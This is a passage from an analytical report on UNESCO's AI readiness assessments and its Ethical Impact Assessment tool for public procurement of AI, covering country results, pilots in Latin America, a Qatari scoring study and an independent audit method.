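| Report published or presented | Bahrain, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Chile, Colombia, El Salvador, Ghana, India, Indonesia, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Ukraine | 15 |
| Launch of the report scheduled for January 2026 | Laos | 1 |
| UNESCO has cited results | Kenya, Senegal, South Africa | 3 |

The date for Laos comes from an event notice by UNESCO (2026). The first row is a minimum, since some reports have surely appeared without being covered in English-language news. Even counting all 19 countries, just over a quarter of the 70 or more enrolled countries have results that the public can read or that UNESCO has quoted.

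A low share does not mean that the other assessments have failed, since some countries joined recently and a government may be holding a finished draft. But an assessment can take far longer than Chile's, which took less than a year. UNESCO named India among its participants in July 2023, and the Indian report came out more than two and a half years later. The size of the consultation may partly explain the time taken, as over 600 people took part, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.

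The announcements also tend to emphasize good news. Arab News, relying on the Saudi Press Agency, reports that UNESCO commended the kingdom's achievements as a "global benchmark". Coverage of El Salvador credits the country's laws with improving its position in regional readiness indicators. Neither description fits well with UNESCO's method, which was designed without rankings, and readers have to consult the country reports to learn about the gaps.

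### Difficulties common to many countries

In the 2025 submission, UNESCO names a recurring difficulty for each of the five dimensions:

- **Legal:** unclear rules on sharing and managing data, for instance on health or the environment.
- **Social and cultural:** too few women, rural people and speakers of local languages in AI projects and datasets.
- **Scientific and educational:** a shortage of technical skills. In South Africa, 15% of the population had basic computer skills and 5% advanced ones, against world averages of about 44% and 7.5%.
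- **Economic:** too little money for research. Indonesia spends 0.2% of GDP on research and development.
- **Technical and infrastructural:** poor access outside the cities. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas have an internet connection and 44% in urban areas, and most of the country's nine data centres are in Nairobi.

Results from other countries support two items on this list, the concentration of data centres and the problem with data sharing. Chile's data centres are mostly in Santiago and Thailand's are mostly in Bangkok. Thailand has a law on open government data and a platform for exchanging data between agencies, but it has no unified, enforceable framework that also covers private companies, and the quality of datasets varies between ministries.

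The urban-rural gap is less widespread. It is wide in Chile and Kenya but small in Thailand, at least for internet access. El Salvador's new national AI strategy, which sets out priorities from the country's readiness assessment, aims to spread the benefits of AI to urban and rural communities.

Not every country is short of AI skills. According to UNESCO, India's country report puts its share of the world's AI talent at 16%. Where skills are short, more research money may not be enough to end the shortage. Thailand spends about six times as large a share of GDP on research and development as Indonesia and still lacks 80,000 AI professionals. UNESCO argues that startups and laboratories cannot get talent without strong research funding. That is plausible, but training and pay matter too, and the Thai country report criticises training programmes that do not match what employers need.

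The two shortage estimates also cannot be compared, because Indonesia's covers all tech workers and Thailand's covers only AI professionals. As a result, Indonesia's estimated gap is more than a hundred times larger than Thailand's, although its population is only about four times as large.

UNESCO's list leaves out some problems that Chile and Thailand share. Neither country required ethical checks on the AI systems its government buys or had specific rules on redress for people harmed by AI, and both had trouble telling whether their policies worked. UNESCO probably omitted these problems because the UN commission had asked about obstacles to using AI in science and innovation, which made research funding and data more relevant than public purchasing. Governments may find these gaps easier to close than the listed ones, since new purchasing rules cost much less than training a new generation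 of engineers.

### The Riyadh forum and the revision of the RAM

Saudi Arabia hosted the fourth Global Forum in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026. DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a place to exchange experience in developing AI policies, regulation and institutions. Riyadh Daily's *Riyadh Hosts UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics*, a Saudi Press Agency notice, said participants would come from 194 countries, UNESCO's entire membership. Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026) reported 1,200 attendees at the opening on 15 September, with over 100 speakers and more than 30 sessions and workshops. Attendance was about the same as in Bangkok. Xinhua does not give the number of countries represented.

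No account of RAM findings or a new enrolment count at Riyadh has come to light. The method may well have come up in one of the sessions, but it does not appear in Xinhua's Arabic report or its English one, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, said governance was struggling to keep pace with AI and that the forum would explore how to put ethical principles into practice. Before the forum, Azoulay's successor, Khaled El-Anany, said countries were increasingly turning the Recommendation into policies, strategies and institutions, according to the Saudi news site Ajel.

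Saudi Arabia, which hosted the Riyadh forum, had its own country report to draw on. In his opening speech, Abdullah Alghamdi, president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, listed a 2021 data protection law, 2022 ethical principles, and a 2026 national framework for managing AI risks. He described the principles as consistent with UNESCO's Recommendation. In Xinhua's account, he did not link any of these measures to the readiness assessment, and the first two predate the assessment questionnaire.

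There is equally little evidence of the promised revision of the RAM. In Bangkok, the partners behind two linked side events, with twenty sessions on subjects from health to peacebuilding, offered to help with it. BRIDGES's *Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures* commits them to "exploring actively" how their ideas could contribute. Their priorities include indigenous knowledge, environmental limits and communities' control over data, but they propose no wording for new questions and set no deadline. There is no sign since then of a revised questionnaire or of UNESCO's planned synthesis of the completed assessments.

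National teams can fill gaps in the questionnaire themselves. The Thai team added material on generative AI, including a national guideline for organisations and the unsettled question of whether copyright law allows developers to train models on protected works. Revising the questionnaire would therefore help well-staffed teams less than it would help people comparing countries, who need every team to cover generative AI.

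## The Ethical Impact Assessment: how it works and how it has been received

Neither Chile nor Thailand required ethical checks on the AI systems its government bought. The Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) is a ready-made set of questions for such a check. UNESCO presents it at the concluding workshop of a RAM so that the country can discuss adopting it. Ethical impact assessment is also the first policy area in UNESCO's Recommendation.

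The original plan was broader. Paris Peace Forum's *Ethical Impact Assessment for AI* (2021) describes a UNESCO project to spread the method among everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle and to help provide redress for people harmed by AI. The published tool, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), is primarily for officials who buy AI systems. In the foreword, Ramos explains that public purchasing is one of the main ways algorithms reach sensitive public services. Developers in companies and government may also use the tool. Users can check whether a system has a redress procedure, but they have to create one themselves if it doesn't.

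### The scoping questions

The EIA has two parts. In the scoping part, the project team works out whether it is ready for a full assessment and whether it should use AI at all.

The team starts by describing what the system does, what problem it addresses and how far the project has got. Multiple-choice questions based on an OECD classification cover the sector, the scale of deployment, and whether the system serves a critical function such as elections or medical care. The team also states whether users can opt out of, challenge or reverse the system's output. It then lists any outside models and data the system depends on, including off-the-shelf models such as ChatGPT. Unlike the RAM questionnaire, the EIA therefore takes account of generative AI.

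Under proportionality, the team explains whether it considered options without an algorithm, or simpler kinds of AI, and why it rejected them. The Recommendation rules out social scoring and mass surveillance, so the team also states whether it intends either use, whether someone else could adapt the system for it, and what safeguards exist. Other questions cover effects on fundamental rights, as well as decisions that are hard to reverse or may involve life and death. For such decisions, the Recommendation requires a human to make the final determination.

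This screen is the closest thing to a veto in the EIA, but it depends on the team's honesty and judgement. UNESCO does not define social scoring or mass surveillance in the document. A ministry that checked every citizen's bank records against benefit payments might classify this as fraud prevention and go ahead.

The team then sets out its governance, including who has the final say and who is responsible for each part of the work. Members also use a worksheet from the Alan Turing Institute to consider how their backgrounds might affect which harms they notice. Finally, they write a plan for involving stakeholders. They identify who the system is most likely to affect, who needs it most and who has the least power to influence it, and state how much these people's views will count. UNESCO warns against treating consultation as "a checklist exercise".

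### The seven sections on principles

The second part has a section for each principle or group of related principles. Each section begins with questions about procedural safeguards, and the table gives examples.

| Section | Examples of questions about safeguards |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | How would the team know if someone had corrupted the data or manipulated the system? |
| Fairness, non-discrimination and diversity | Does accuracy differ between groups? Can people with disabilities use the system? |
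| Sustainability | Has the team measured power consumption? How will it dispose of old hardware? |
| Privacy and data protection | Does the system need every type of data it uses? Can people have their data deleted? |
| Human oversight and determination | Does a person review decisions before they take effect, and who can override them? |
| Transparency and explainability; accountability and responsibility | Do people learn that AI contributed to a decision about them, and can they appeal? |
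| Awareness and literacy | Can the public find information about the system online, in suitable language? |

The team then fills in one table of likely good effects and another of likely bad ones. It rates the size and likelihood of each effect, and describes who would feel it and for how long. For harms, it also rates how easily the people affected could return to their previous situation. The scale for the gravity of a harm runs from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic", which includes loss of life.

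For each harm, the team explains how far existing safeguards reduce it and what more the team must do. It also specifies what would justify stopping the system immediately and how long redress would take in less extreme cases. UNESCO adapted this framework from human rights impact assessments, which focus on people, and extended it to the environment and other living organisms.

The assessment has no formula for combining the ratings and no threshold above which a buyer must reject a system. UNESCO acknowledges that severity is "a relative and not an absolute concept", and two teams could easily rate the same harm differently. The written reasons UNESCO asks for beside each rating are therefore more useful than the rating itself, because a reader can disagree with them.

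### When to fill it in, and who answers

UNESCO recommends starting the EIA in the design phase, before buying the system. The team returns to it during procurement, when the answers can help in choosing a supplier and writing the contract, and at regular intervals after deployment. In these later reviews, the team also reports how well the system has achieved its aim. This is more direct than the RAM's question about efficacy.

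Officials who buy a system often don't know how it works. UNESCO therefore tells them to answer as many of the assessment's questions as they can and then consult the supplier or others with the necessary knowledge. They can put the remaining questions into the tender documents and use the answers to help choose between bidders. Which questions the buyer can answer depends on the case. A buyer that supplies its own data, for example, can answer most of the privacy section and some of the questions about bias.

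A bidder has a reason to give flattering answers, and an official who wants the project to go ahead may not look at those answers very critically. UNESCO does not require anyone outside the project to check the completed form. It encourages public bodies to publish the form but doesn't require them to, even though transparency is one of the tool's two stated goals. Publication would be the easiest safeguard, since it would let competitors, journalists and the people affected contest the answers.

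### A hypothetical example

Suppose a ministry wants to buy a system that flags benefit claims that may contain errors or fraud. The ministry has records of past claims but doesn't yet know what suppliers will offer. It might divide the questions as follows.

| Subject | Questions the ministry could answer | Questions for bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Would a simpler claim form or more caseworkers achieve the same result? | Why is this AI method better than a simpler one? |
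| Fairness | Do the past records reflect biased decisions? | Does the error rate differ by age, sex, disability or language? |
| Privacy | Which personal data does the task require? | How does the product store and delete data? |
| Human oversight | Which officials may override a flag? | Does the software let them do so before a payment stops? |
| Transparency | How will claimants learn about the system and appeal? | Can the product explain a flag, and may public authorities obtain its code? |

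One likely harm is that the system wrongly flags people with irregular incomes and delays their payments. The ministry might rate it "serious", UNESCO's term for a temporary loss of dignity or autonomy. Claimants would be the primary affected group and their families the secondary one. A short delay might cause only stress and extra costs, which UNESCO uses as examples of harm with medium remediability. Remediability would be lower if a family lost its home.

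The ministry couldn't estimate how likely this harm was until it had error rates from the bidders, preferably from tests on its own records. It could then write a safeguard into the contract, such as requiring a caseworker to review each flag before any payment stops. It could also decide in advance the error rate at which it would switch the system off.

### The pilots in Latin America

UNESCO tested the EIA in Latin America with GobLab UAI, a public innovation laboratory at Chile's Adolfo Ibáñez University. Apolitical, an online network for public servants, describes the pilots in a case study and gives 2024 as the launch year. The case study is a short secondhand summary written with the help of AI, so its details may not be fully reliable.

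| Country | Participants | Systems | Issues that emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Bogotá's city government | Chatico, a chatbot for city services | Management of citizens' data; whether governance of the chatbot was sufficient |
| Peru | Five public bodies, brought together by the government's digital secretariat | Systems in agriculture, energy regulation, environmental certification and education | The need for a method that suits very different systems |
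| Paraguay | Excelsis, a private firm | A generative AI chatbot for company data | Gaps between the EIA and national regulation |

Participants told the organisers that the assessment made them examine parts of their work they had not looked at closely before and started new conversations about responsible AI in their organisations. Several teams called the experience transformative. These are participants' own impressions, and they concern the discussion more than the systems. The questions raised about Chatico are more specific, but Apolitical notes that the published record doesn't detail what changes followed in any of the pilots. People outside Bogotá's government therefore can't tell from it whether the chatbot now handles personal data differently.

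A team typically needed one or two working sessions of about half a day each. Even a small public body can spare that time, and a RAM takes much longer. But half a day is too short to test a system's accuracy across groups or to consult the people it affects. A team that finishes so quickly has probably produced a list of things to find out, which is useful before a purchase but is not the full assessment described in UNESCO's document.

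Chile had tested the EIA even earlier, by October 2023, in a purchasing pilot at its social security agency. The project aimed to predict which people would fail to collect benefits they were owed. No results from the test appear to have been published.

### What users asked for, and the revision

The teams in the 2024 pilots made four main requests:

- an interactive online version
- a modular structure, so that institutions can concentrate on the subjects most relevant to them
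- plainer, less technical language
- more environmental and social indicators

Plainer language would make the assessment easier to use. In the fairness section, for example, the team has to say whether the system aims for "individual fairness, demographic parity, equal opportunity", or some other technical definition. Few purchasing officers will know these terms, and the document refers them to a law journal article for a list.

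The request for environmental indicators is more surprising, because the EIA already has a section on sustainability that covers raw materials, electricity and recycling. Most of its questions are open or yes-or-no, so users may have wanted figures they could compare. Adding indicators would also make the tool longer, which makes the request for modules more important. With modules, though, a team could skip the subject on which its system is weakest. UNESCO could reduce this risk by keeping the scoping part compulsory and requiring a reason for every section left out.

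It is less clear what would help in Paraguay, because Apolitical does not specify the gaps in regulation. UNESCO says in the 2023 document that users will need to adapt the EIA to each country's rules. They can remove questions that don't fit, but adapting the EIA cannot create a law that is missing. If people have no legal right to appeal against an automated decision, for example, a buyer can record this and promise them an appeal in the contract or in its own procedures.

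According to Apolitical, UNESCO says it is already using the recommendations to revise the tool. It is premature to conclude from this, as Apolitical does, that the pilots "changed the method", because the 2023 document is still the only known version of the EIA.

### A scoring matrix from Qatar

*From principles to practice* (Isaifan, Tawalbeh and Hasna, 2025) uses the EIA as the basis for a matrix that rates AI learning platforms for schools in the Gulf, and adds the total score that UNESCO left out. The three researchers all work for Qatar's national committee for qualifications and academic accreditation. They rated seven platforms on 18 ethical and educational criteria, using a five-point scale, and converted the results into scores out of 100.

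The published scores match simple totals out of 90, the maximum for 18 criteria with five points each. The middle column gives these totals.

| Platform | Points out of 90 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | 67 | 74.4% |
| CENTURY Tech | 61 | 67.8% |
| MATHia | 61 | 67.8% |
| Knewton Alta | 53 | 58.9% |
| AltSchool | 52 | 57.8% |
| Querium | 49 | 54.4% |
| Squirrel AI | 47 | 52.2% |

Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the American non-profit Khan Academy, did well on adaptive learning, dashboards and ethics but was weaker on Arabic and compliance with local rules. Isaifan and colleagues recommended it "with Minor Adaptation", while the four lowest-scoring platforms needed "Significant Localization". The label for Khanmigo seems optimistic, since their own plan for introducing it includes adding Arabic, adapting the curriculum, training teachers in AI ethics and storing data locally.

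The scores are also reported with more decimal precision than the method can support. One extra point on one criterion raises a score by 1.1 percentage points, which is the difference between Knewton Alta and AltSchool. Because the totals appear to give every criterion the same weight, good teaching features can make up for poor data protection. UNESCO's tables don't allow this because the team has to deal with each harm separately.

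The most useful finding is that support for Arabic and Islamic culture was poor across the seven global platforms in the study. The finding does not cover the whole market. Isaifan and colleagues left out two Arabic-language platforms, Saudi Arabia's Noon Academy and Qatar's Fanar, because there was too little public documentation to assess them. A ministry using the EIA to buy a platform could ask those suppliers for the missing information.

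The study is better evidence that the EIA can inspire a local tool than that the EIA works. Isaifan and colleagues describe the EIA as having five phases, from "Pre-Design" to "Decommissioning", whereas UNESCO's document consists of scoping questions and sections on principles. They also compared products in general, while UNESCO's method assesses one system in the setting where a particular buyer will use it.

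### The forums and other researchers

The EIA has received much less attention than the RAM at the Global Forums. There is no known account of what speakers said about it in Prague or Kranj. In Bangkok, a research workshop with 36 papers included ethical impact assessment among its topics, according to *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026) by IRCAI, an AI research centre in Ljubljana under UNESCO's auspices. IRCAI does not specify whether any of the papers examined UNESCO's own tool. At the opening in Riyadh, Alghamdi urged delegates to "turn shared principles into action". The EIA exists for that purpose, but Xinhua's report does not mention it.

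Detailed independent criticism is also scarce. *Revisiting Sustainability by Design in AI Protocol Governance* (2026) uses the EIA and the RAM only as an analogy for how institutions can monitor and correct technical standards. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) drew on the EIA to develop their own method for assessing AI projects that claim to serve the public good. They value the EIA's broad coverage and do not criticise it, but their method uses different assessors.

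In their method, outside auditors examine a system already in use. The auditors request technical documents and hold at least four interviews with the project's organisational and technical leads, covering 68 topics and 218 questions. If necessary, they also interview users or people affected by the system. They then rate the results and present them in a form the public can debate.

This method addresses the EIA's main weakness, the lack of an independent check, but it takes much longer. It also requires the project owners' consent and comes too late to help a ministry decide whether to buy a system. Züger and colleagues had so far tested it only on a project at their own institute. A ministry could combine the two by using the EIA before the purchase and requiring the supplier, in the contract, to cooperate with a later audit.
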